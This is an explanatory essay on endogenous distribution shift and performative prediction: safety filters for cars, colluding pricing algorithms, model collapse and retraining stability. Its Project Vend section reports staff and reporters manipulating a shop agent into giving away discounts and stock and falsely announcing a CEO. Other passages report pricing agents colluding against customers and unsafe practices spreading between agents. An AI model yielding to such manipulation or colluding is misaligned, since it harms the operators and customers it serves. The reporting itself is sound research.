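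This is only a sufficient condition. It assumes that the others' adaptations hurt the agent enough to outweigh the direct gain. Whether this holds in real deployments is an empirical question, and the paper is a position paper based on other people's studies, with no experiments of its own.

### People, institutions and algorithms

Trivedi and colleagues divide the adaptations into three channels. First, people change their habits and skills. Writers who use auto-complete drift towards the suggested phrases and vary their wording less. Second, institutions rewrite their rules. When insurers began to set premiums from monitored braking and acceleration, drivers had a reason to drive differently, and the insurers then had to set prices for drivers whose behaviour their pricing had changed. Third, other algorithms retrain or react automatically. On an electricity grid, many devices that respond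 to the same price signal can all switch on and then off together, which makes demand swing instead of smoothing it.

The channels operate at different speeds. A company can update a model within days, while people take weeks or months to form new habits, and institutions can take years to change their rules. Condition 3 from robotics requires change to be slower than learning, so it might hold for legislation but fail for rival software.

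Trivedi and colleagues treat several cases of lost skill as empirical evidence of self-undermining, but the cases don't support that conclusion. Self-undermining requires a system's performance in deployment to fall. Studies do find that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, but this doesn't make the navigation system perform any worse. There is much better evidence that people change than that their changes worsen the performance of the system that caused them.

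### Drift, new states and altered memory

Telling endogenous change from exogenous drift requires asking what would have happened under a different policy. Timing is a poor guide, since rain can start on the day the car arrives in town without the car having caused it.

An agent's model can also fail because the agent has gone somewhere new. A car's braking model is wrong the first time the car turns onto a gravel track, even though the gravel itself hasn't changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, makes the corresponding distinction for statistical models. A covariate shift changes the mix of cases but not the relation between features and outcomes, while a concept shift changes that relation. A hospital triage system that alters when patients arrive changes only the mix, because the same symptoms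 still indicate the same illnesses. A model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted can change the relation, because doctors give the high-risk patients extra care and those patients then stay out of hospital.

Fybish and Susnjak call both shifts endogenous because the model caused them, but the difference between them matters a good deal for a safety filter. On gravel, the filter needs more data, and what it learns there remains true. After a change in the relation, its old data are misleading, and collecting more of them beforehand would not have helped.

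The agent's own memory or weights may also change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents built on language models fail, describes how agents' actions can change the environment and create feedback loops, and it separately lists outdated world models in persistent memory as a failure mechanism. For example, if an agent records that a supplier charges $10 and never checks again, its record becomes outdated when the supplier raises the price, even though the agent didn't cause the increase. Engineers can inspect an agent's memory and restore last month's copy, but they can't reset the habits of a town's drivers in the same way.

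### Hot brakes and drivers who learn

Hard braking heats a car's brakes, and they fade when they overheat. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 20 m/s has 300 kJ of kinetic energy, and braking to a stop turns nearly all of it into heat. If it takes 15 kJ to warm the brake discs by 1 °C, each stop warms them by about 20 °C, and ten stops in quick succession warm them by about 200 °C. If the car can then brake at only 6 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it needs 33.3 m to stop, but a safety filter still set to 8 m/s² allows only 25 m.

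Unlike ordinary brake wear, fading is too fast to treat as exogenous. It is endogenous by the definition above, because at the same speed and the same gap, full braking has a different result after an aggressive drive than after a gentle one. The remedy is to add the temperature T to the state. The filter then requires

d ≥ v² / (2a(T)),

where a(T) is the braking rate at temperature T, and the model gains one more equation, in which braking raises T and airflow lowers it. With temperature in the state, P no longer depends on the policy. The filter can even plan around the effect, for example by refusing to let the car descend a mountain so fast that the brakes would be too hot at the bottom.

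Every time the car brakes for a driver who cuts in, it avoids a collision but rewards the manoeuvre. Drivers who learn that the car always yields are harder to deal with. The car's designers may respond by widening the safety margin, which changes its policy again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this problem for robots that move among other reactive agents. The designer records the other agents' movements while the robot runs without a margin, uses conformal prediction to calculate a margin from the prediction errors, and then switches it on. The other agents now react to a more cautious robot, so the recorded errors no longer apply to them. The paper uses the term "endogenous distribution shift" only for shifts caused by a change to the system's own controller.

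### Is the state description just incomplete?

The brakes suggest an objection to the whole idea. If a temperature sensor makes P fixed again, perhaps every policy-dependent rule is a sign that the designer left something out of the state. Let *m* be whatever is missing. Then

P_π(s′|s,a) = Σ_m P(s′|s,m,a) · Pr_π(m|s,a),

where Pr_π(m|s,a) is how often the missing part takes the value *m* when the agent is in *s* and takes *a*. The rule on the right-hand side, P(s′|s,m,a), has no subscript. The policy affects only the mix of hidden conditions.

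In the town, *m* could be whether a neighbouring driver has learned that automated cars yield. Suppose drivers who have learned this cut in 30% of the time and other drivers do so 2% of the time. The overall cut-in rate is then 4.8% if 10% of drivers have learned it, and 24.4% if 80% have. The rate rises because more drivers have learned it, while the behaviour of each type stays the same.

Game theorists use the same device. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, divide the state of a market into an ordinary part and a "context" that the players can't observe. They note that adding a probability distribution over contexts turns the family of games into a single well-defined game.

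The objection is mathematically correct, so whether a change counts as endogenous depends on how the system is described. Hot brakes are a change in the rule for a filter without a temperature sensor, but an ordinary state transition for a filter with one. Still, the existence of a complete description is little help to an engineer, who has to identify *m*, measure it, and write down how it evolves.

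That is easy for brakes but hard for people, because a car's sensors register a vehicle's position and speed, not what its driver has concluded about automated cars. The clearest evidence that a driver has learned to cut in is that the driver cuts in, and by then the gap is gone. A manufacturer could track individual drivers, but Trivedi and colleagues object that predicting people in this much detail means watching them across parts of life that they keep apart.

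Temperature is one number, and physics limits how it can change, but there is no limit to the kinds of response people can have. A driver who discovers that the cars yield might cut in, tailgate, post a video that teaches others the trick, or ask the council to give the cars their own lane. Even if the designer adds a variable for every response anyone has thought of, someone may respond in a new way. Trivedi and colleagues add that the number of possible joint behaviours grows explosively with the number of participants. The usual way to keep the problem manageable is to treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, which again relies on the failed assumption that their behaviour won't change in response to the agent.

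Giving an agent a longer record of past events does not make its problem stationary. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that a pricing algorithm can include its rivals' last few prices in the state, which keeps the set of states finite and fixed. But while the rivals are still learning, their responses to the same past prices change from one period to the next.

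Others may respond to the agent's policy before the agent has acted. If a manufacturer announces that its new cars will always yield, some drivers may cut in on the first morning. No history of states and actions can account for that, because there is no history yet. The missing variable is the policy itself. In an extreme version of this, the economist Bruno Salcedo argued in 2015 that optimised pricing algorithms inevitably reach a collusive outcome. His argument depends on each algorithm being able to observe and "decode" the others from time to time, and Calvano and colleagues regard its practical relevance as controversial. A designer could also include the policy, π, in the state, but then every revision of the safety filter would change one of the variables that the filter uses to predict what people will do.

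There is still some hope of modeling other people. A trial with fifty cars in one town would reveal something about how drivers learn, although Trivedi and colleagues are right that nobody can observe in advance what the full deployment will do among people who know about it. A filter might work well for years with a single extra variable for the share of drivers who have learned, but it would be much harder to tell when that variable was no longer enough.

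### Riskier states in a traffic-monitoring system

Language-model agents can create problems for themselves without changing any rule. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes that over a long interaction an agent's actions can move a system into risky states, where the agent becomes more likely to take further risky actions. Experiments in a setting modelled on traffic monitoring confirmed the effect.

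An agent's safety record becomes an unreliable guide to its future behavior when its own actions change the environment. Suppose an agent takes a risky action in 1% of steps while the system is in a normal state, and each such action tips the system into a risky state. In the risky state, the agent takes risky actions in 20% of steps, and the system has a 10% chance per step of returning to normal. In the long run, the system spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, of its time in the risky state, and the agent's overall rate of risky actions is 2.7%. Testers who ran only short trials, each starting in the normal state, would report a rate close to 1%.

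The agent causes the bad states, but the paper describes the process as a Markov decision process, in which the transition rule doesn't depend on the policy. By the definition above, the agent therefore meets new states under unchanged dynamics. A safety filter of the kind used in robotics suits this case quite well in principle, because its guarantee covers even a controller whose decisions get worse under bad conditions. Somebody still has to specify which states of a traffic-monitoring system are risky, though.

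### Pricing algorithms that learn against each other

Pricing software offers a much purer case, because in a simulation the researchers can remove every outside cause. Calvano and colleagues let two algorithms compete in a simulated market. In each period both set a price, demand divides between the two products, and each algorithm receives its profit. The algorithms use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one entry Q(s,a) for every combination of state and action. Here the state consists of recent prices, the action is the next price, and the entry estimates the long-run profit. After each period, the algorithm updates one entry:

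Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · (profit + δ · max Q(s′,a′)).

The learning rate α determines how far one observation moves an entry, δ discounts future profit, and the maximum is taken over the prices a′ available in the next state. With α = 0.15, if an entry is 10 and the new estimate is 14, the entry becomes 10.6. The algorithm usually chooses the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it tries one at random.

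The algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. They did so without communicating, and nobody had instructed them to collude. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high level. The effect was weaker with three or four firms but remained substantial. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

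The link between a price and the profit it brings changes during learning, because that profit depends on how the rival will respond, and the rival is updating its own table. Demand is deterministic in the baseline market, so only the two algorithms can cause this change. Part of it is exogenous from either algorithm's point of view, because the rival would have experimented at random against any opponent. The rest is endogenous, because each algorithm learns from the other's prices.

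The definition gives a different answer once the tables have settled, because each algorithm then responds to recent prices by a fixed rule. The price war that follows a cut is part of that rule, so an opponent who knew the rule could predict the war from the state alone. The case also fits poorly with self-undermining, which requires that other actors' adaptations hurt the agent. Here, the adaptations raise both firms' profits at the customers' expense.

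Later work has narrowed the finding. Eschenbaum and colleagues took algorithms that had learned to collude and matched them with rivals from other training runs. Collusion consistently broke down and prices fell to roughly the competitive level, because each algorithm had fitted its strategy to one opponent. Further learning could restore collusion, but it took so many periods that the researchers doubt it would be feasible in a real market. When the algorithms could use only their own past prices, collusion survived the change of opponent in some settings. The experimenters swapped the rivals, so the shift in these tests was exogenous, but the results show how narrow a learned model of another agent can be.

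The price wars can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) exposed pairs of trained algorithms to a price shock and found that the one that had deviated then cut its price below where it had started. This looks more like two algorithms returning to a familiar price than a planned punishment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites work in which Q-learning with enough random exploration produced no collusion, and finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set real prices. But other kinds of algorithm have also produced high prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that neural-network algorithms learned collusive strategies faster in a subset of runs, and Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled above the competitive level.

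High prices can emerge even when neither firm has a strategy for raising them. In the model of *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two firms fit simple demand models to market data by least squares, and each sets whatever price maximises its immediate profit. They don't communicate or punish each other. Prices converge to the competitive level in the long run, but along the way they repeatedly jump to collusive levels and then fall back through a period of price cuts. This result is more instructive for safety filters. Each firm keeps refitting its model to recent data, as a careful engineer would recommend, but the data keep misleading both firms because both are learning from them.

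Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how the stations set prices, so the causal link is less certain than in a simulation.

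### An AI-run shop

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and metal objects then became popular. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, and the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Staff also persuaded Claudius to give out discount codes, which other customers then used to bargain down their own quotes.

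Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better tools and an AI "CEO" that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The CEO contributed little to these gains. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering. It also helped that the staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

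The new tricks had little in common with the old ones. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Others tried to buy gold bars below their market value. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, somebody persuaded Claudius to announce that an employee had been elected the actual CEO. A filter designed after the first phase would have checked for excessive discounts and missed all of these. Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire inventory.

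What customers wanted and how they bargained stopped following earlier patterns. It is plausible, but not established, that Claudius caused this. Employees tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, so its responses can't have prompted them to start. What they tried next probably depended on what had worked, but boredom would also explain why they changed tactics. Anthropic observed the change without measuring it, altered several parts of the shop over the same months, and had no comparison shop with a stricter agent. Some failures had nothing to do with the environment. In the first phase, for instance, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

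Andon Labs has since moved on to full-sized businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and pricing. In *On Running a Real Business*, the shop's agent writes that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI and that this won't sustain a three-year lease. If so, some of the shop's early sales come from demand that the agent's presence created and that will fade, so a model fitted to those months would overestimate later demand and lead the agent to order too much stock.

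Newer models are better at running a shop. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of about $15,500, compared with about $10,900 for Claude Opus 4.7. A high balance is good evidence of competence, but it doesn't predict what real users, such as a group of journalists, will try next. Other agents complicate matters further. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

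### AI-written text in training data

People now publish a great deal of text that language models wrote, and later models learn from it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Quality declined over the generations, and by the ninth, a passage that had begun with church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline model collapse. It was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in every round.

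When each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences. The chance that a given sample lacks the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if it does, no later generation can learn the phrase. Variety also shrinks. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to M data points by maximum likelihood, then draws M new points from that curve for the next generation to fit. The expected variance falls by a factor of 1 − 1/M each time. With M = 100, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500.

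Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment discarded nearly all the old data, whereas new text on the real web is added to the old. They analysed the simple case of linear regression, with fresh noise added in each generation. If every generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the noise from generation *i* affects only 1/*i* of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/*i*². The total error therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error, however long the process runs. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

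Later in 2024, however, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found that even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the earlier reply, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that several of the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting the original data.

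As models add text to the web, the assumption that web text shows how people write becomes outdated. Whether the agent caused this change depends on what counts as the agent. In the laboratory, the researchers created the feedback loop themselves by feeding each model its predecessor's output. On the web, any one model contributes a small share of the new text, so most of the shift is exogenous for its developer, who could do little to prevent it, but endogenous for the AI industry as a whole.

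It is also unclear how far the process has gone outside the laboratory. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, notes that agents editing pages at scale could make web content less diverse, but describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which language models measurably influence how people write. Both may well be right, since a change in people's wording can be measurable but still too small to harm the next model. The regression result suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which data developers keep when they retrain. A developer who discards old data because they are out of date removes what keeps the error bounded.

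## Whether repeated retraining catches up

Retraining a stale model on fresh data works when the environment changes but doesn't respond to the model, as when a road gets wet. When other drivers respond to each new model, retraining may never converge, and if it does, the resulting model may not be a good one.

### A gap that other drivers fill

Suppose a car leaves a safety margin in front of it and other drivers fill part of the gap. They would encroach by 1 m even if the car left no margin, and each metre of margin draws them in by a further *a* metres. Every month the engineers set the margin to the encroachment they last observed:

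next margin = 1 + a · (present margin)

With a = 0.5 and a starting margin of 1 m, the margin grows to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 m and settles at 2 m. Drivers then encroach by 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 m, so the engineers have no reason to change the margin when they collect new data. With a = 1.2, the margin goes from 1 m to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 m and keeps growing, because each extra metre of margin leads to 1.2 m of extra encroachment.

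Capping the margin at 10 m would stop the second sequence, but drivers encroach by 13 m at that margin, so it would be 3 m too small. With no margin, the shortfall would be only 1 m.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this kind of feedback. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

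The theory replaces the usual fixed source of data with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people are living with that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model's error on a data point *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

Retraining takes the data produced by the present model θ_t and finds the parameters that fit them best:

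θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ)

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

The first formula compares models on one fixed set of data, while the second evaluates each model on the data that it would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that this makes optimality much harder to check. A developer can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

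A coin-flipping example by Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable model can differ from the performative optimum. In a simplified version, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ, and the forecast influences the coin, whose true chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable value is θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 75%. The optimal value is θ = 1/3, where the forecast is 83% and the true chance is 77%. This forecast is too high, but it makes heads more likely and the result easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Looking for the performative optimum can therefore favor models that make people more predictable.

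The basic theory also assumes that D stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. It leaves out changes that the model doesn't cause (exogenous drift) and people whose responses depend on earlier deployments.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1.

The symbol ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, for example, loan applicants adjust each feature they control by ε times its weight in the bank's model.

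The other two symbols describe the loss function. β limits how fast its gradient can change when the data or the parameters change. γ is its minimum curvature. If the loss curves sharply around its lowest point, a shift in the data moves that point only a little, so a large γ helps retraining converge.

If the loss for the margin is half the squared difference between margin and encroachment, then β and γ are both 1, ε is *a*, and the condition is that *a* must be below 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so convergence can be slow. With *a* = 0.9, the stable margin is 10 m, and monthly updates would take 43 months to get from 1 m to within 10 cm of it.

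When the response is weak, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how strongly the loss depends on the data. But closeness requires a much weaker response than convergence does. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that retraining can satisfy the convergence condition and still end at the model with the highest performative risk.

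For example, consider a firm that makes θ units at a total cost of ½θ² and sells each at the going price *z*. Buyers value the product more when more people use it, so the price rises with output, with z = 0.75θ. Each month the firm assumes the last price will hold however much it makes, and chooses the most profitable output, which is θ = z. If it starts with 4 units, it observes a price of 3 and cuts output to 3. The price then drops to 2.25, the firm cuts again, and output shrinks towards zero. Here εβ/γ is 0.75, so the theorem correctly predicts convergence. But profit falls from 4 to 2.25 after the first cut and eventually approaches zero, the lowest profit possible at any level of output.

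Developers can force convergence by penalising large parameters, which raises γ. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the margin example with a = 1.2, adding a penalty equal to a quarter of the squared margin changes the update to (1 + 1.2m)/1.5, where *m* is the current margin. The margin then settles at 3.33 metres, but drivers encroach by 5 metres.

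### When no single model settles

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that recommends a small road after a concert, and so many drivers follow the advice that the road jams. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple version of such a self-defeating forecast. If the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If it is lower, they come and the road jams. When a model retrained on the last outcome forecasts 0, the road jams, so it next forecasts 1. The road is then clear, and the forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1 forever. No forecast is stable. The optimal forecast is one half, although the outcome is always either a jam or a clear road.

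The sudden jump in behaviour at one half causes this problem. Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff, for example when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. At least one stable model exists if the response has no jumps, the loss is convex, and the parameters lie in a bounded range.

Finding a stable model can still be impractical. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that computing one is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is more than slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method. The result holds even for a squared loss and a response that is linear apart from a constant. Any method that relies on retraining can also need exponentially many steps. Both results concern worst cases with many parameters. For a single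 margin with a continuous response, engineers could find a stable value by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and discarding half.

A more hopeful result applies to strong responses if part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this part the stable signal, with the intrinsic quality of an item as an example. Hardt proves that suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of the stable signal, even when the model's own influence is far larger, and extends the analysis to language models trained on model-generated text. However, the direction gives only relative sizes. If drivers would by themselves encroach by 2 m from the left and 1 m from the right, the direction would give only the two-to-one ratio. Relative sizes are enough to rank items by quality, but setting a safety margin requires the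 actual distances.

### Mixing several models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the hardness result by no longer requiring a single model. The developer keeps the whole series of models θ₁, …, θ_T and draws one at random for each use. This mixture is stable if no fixed model would have had lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

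Their method uses no-regret algorithms, which come from the study of learning against an opponent. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ(z_t; θ)

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that Regret_T/T shrinks towards zero, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data to test it on. People who respond to a deployed model also act after seeing it, so the guarantee covers them without any assumption about how they respond. Farina and Perdomo prove that the evenly weighted mixture misses exact stability by at most Regret_T/T on average.

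One such algorithm makes a small change to ordinary retraining: the developer fits each new model to all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. In the traffic example, the forecast then becomes the average of all past outcomes. After a first forecast of 1 and a clear road, the next forecasts are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and they approach 1/2. Keeping old data helps here, as it did with language models trained on their own output, but the road still jams every other day.

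Farina and Perdomo compare what is possible for a single model and for a mixture. T is the number of rounds, and the rates leave out logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Single stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| εβ/γ below 1 | Error falls as 1/T | Error falls as 1/T |
| εβ/γ clearly above 1 | PPAD-complete | Error falls as 1/T |
| Any convex loss, any response | May not exist | Error falls as 1/√T |
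| Squared or logarithmic loss, any response | May not exist | Error falls as 1/T |

The result extends to several learners whose models all affect the same people. An earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues required the square root of the sum of the squared εβ/γ values to stay below 1, which four companies with a value of 0.5 each would not satisfy. There is no such limit if every company uses a no-regret algorithm. The result also covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, but then it guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arrived.

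That comparison with hindsight is limited because it scores other models on the same data, although they would have produced different data. In the margin example with a = 1.2 and a cap of 10 m, averaging over past months slows the climb, but the margin still ends at the cap. This result counts as stable because no permitted margin is closer to the encroachment of 13 m. The comparison doesn't account for the fact that a smaller margin would have attracted less encroachment.

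A random mixture may also be awkward in a safety filter, since the same situation could get a 2 m margin one day and a 5 m margin the next. The number of models is also a practical problem, because a platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), shows that roughly d·log(1/e) deployments are enough, where *d* is the number of parameters and *e* is the tolerated error. After each deployment, the developer measures which way the loss slopes and uses this to rule out part of the remaining parameter space. A separate calculation then sets the weights of the mixture.

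For ten parameters and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the general rate for convex losses in the table gives 10,000. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when the tolerated error is below 1/d. But for a network with a million parameters, the new formula gives millions of deployments, and the older method needs fewer.

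The follow-up also shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. But the method requires a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. The losses used to train neural networks are generally not convex in the network's parameters, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to learned world models.

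### Policies instead of forecasts

An agent chooses actions over time, and its policy can change both the rewards and the transition rule it faces, which is endogenous change as defined earlier. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to this case. Let V(π; π′) be the total discounted reward from running policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. A policy π_S is stable if no other policy earns more in the environment that π_S produces:

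V(π_S; π_S) ≥ V(π; π_S) for every π

An optimal policy maximises V(π; π).

Mandal and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions, which are like an inspector's choice between inspecting and staying at home. If the inspector inspects on a share θ of days, an inspection is worth 0.5 − 0.2θ, because fewer cheats are left to catch. A day at home is worth 0.5 + 0.2θ, because people behave better. With inspections on a quarter of days, the average is 0.525 a day. In data from those days, staying at home is worth 0.55 and inspecting only 0.45, so retraining produces a policy that never inspects. Without the deterrent, the average falls to 0.5. Never inspecting is the only stable policy in this example.

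Retraining a policy raises a further difficulty, since a change in the transition rule also changes which patterns of behaviour are possible. Mandal and colleagues prove convergence by adding a penalty, with weight λ, that spreads the agent's visits over states and actions. The theorem requires

λ > 12·S^{3/2}·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − g)⁴,

where S is the number of states, g is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, λ has to exceed about 2 million. If each step pays at most 1, the total reward can't exceed 10, so a penalty that heavy would leave the policy almost indifferent to reward.

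In simulation, retraining converged with far smaller penalties than the theorem requires. Mandal and colleagues used a grid on which one agent proposed each move and others could override it by giving up some reward. The first agent retrained repeatedly as the others responded to its policy. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the others' response was very sharp. With a smoother response, it converged once λ was large enough. The theorem's condition therefore seems far too cautious for this grid, but the results don't provide a rule for choosing λ in a town full of drivers.

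People also adjust gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models each round's environment as depending on both the previous environment and the current policy. Suppose drivers encroach by 1 m when the car introduces a 1 m margin, and each week they move halfway to their eventual response of 1.5 m. Engineers who retrain after one week observe 1.25 m. If they wait three weeks, they observe 1.44 m, which is closer to the eventual response, but the car drives with too small a margin for longer.

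Rank and colleagues compare retraining every round, retraining only after several rounds, and a mixed method that also waits but uses data from all the rounds since the last retraining, giving recent rounds more weight. In their theory, waiting reduces the number of retrainings, although it may take more rounds in total. In 20 simulated trials of each method, the mixed one settled fastest. They measured how close each policy came to the last policies of the same run, which shows how quickly a method settles but not how good the result is. Adaptive filters in robotics need to learn faster than conditions change, but here it can help to learn more slowly than people respond, so that the data show their full response.

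All these methods aim for stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead presents the first method proved to reach an optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. The method deploys slightly altered versions of the current policy, measures how well each performs in the environment it produces, and moves the policy in the direction that improved performance. An inspector who inspects on 10% of days would try 8% and 12%, earn 0.513 and 0.518, and start to inspect more. Retraining cannot find this improvement because it treats people's behaviour as fixed while searching for a better policy.

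The proof requires a smooth response, a penalty strong enough to outweigh the environment's shifts, and an agent that keeps visiting every state. The number of trials grows roughly as 1/e⁴ for a tolerated error *e*, so an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 10,000 trials, ignoring constants. A simulator can run that many, but if real people needed a month to respond to each trial, running them in sequence would take more than 800 years.

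### A good fit to a harmful world

Convergence does not guarantee safety in the rounds before the margin settles. In the margin example with a = 0.5, drivers encroach by 1.5 m when the margin is 1 m, and by 1.75 m when it is 1.5 m. The margin is too small in every round until it settles, first by 0.5 m, then 0.25 m, then 0.125 m. No-regret guarantees apply to averages, and a crash in the third round hardly affects an average over 10,000 rounds, so protecting people during the early rounds requires a separate guarantee.

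Retraining may also settle into a bad state. Suppose a bank forecasts the default rate for a group of borrowers. If the forecast is below 20%, the bank charges its normal interest rate and 5% of the borrowers default. If the forecast is 20% or more, it charges a high rate and 40% default. Both 5% and 40% are stable forecasts, because each produces the default rate it predicts. Two stable forecasts are possible only because the default rate responds strongly to the forecast. When εβ/γ < 1, there is just one stable model, but it can still be harmful.

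The first few rounds can determine which interest rate the bank settles on. If it starts with a sample of 20 borrowers who pay the normal rate, there is a 1.6% chance that at least four of them default. The bank then forecasts a default rate of 20% or more and raises its interest rate, and 40% of the next borrowers default. Retraining on thousands of these borrowers would confirm the high forecast. If the bank started this way with 1,000 separate groups of borrowers, about 16 groups would end up paying the high rate because of an unlucky first sample.

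Choosing the performatively optimal model would solve the problem here, because the low forecast also has the lower squared error, 0.0475 against 0.24. But suppose the high rate caused 99% of borrowers to default. The high forecast would then have an error of only 0.0099, and the optimal model would be the one that makes nearly everyone default. A filter that adapts to prediction errors would make no correction, because the forecast of 99% would be right.

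## Safety filters among people and robots that react

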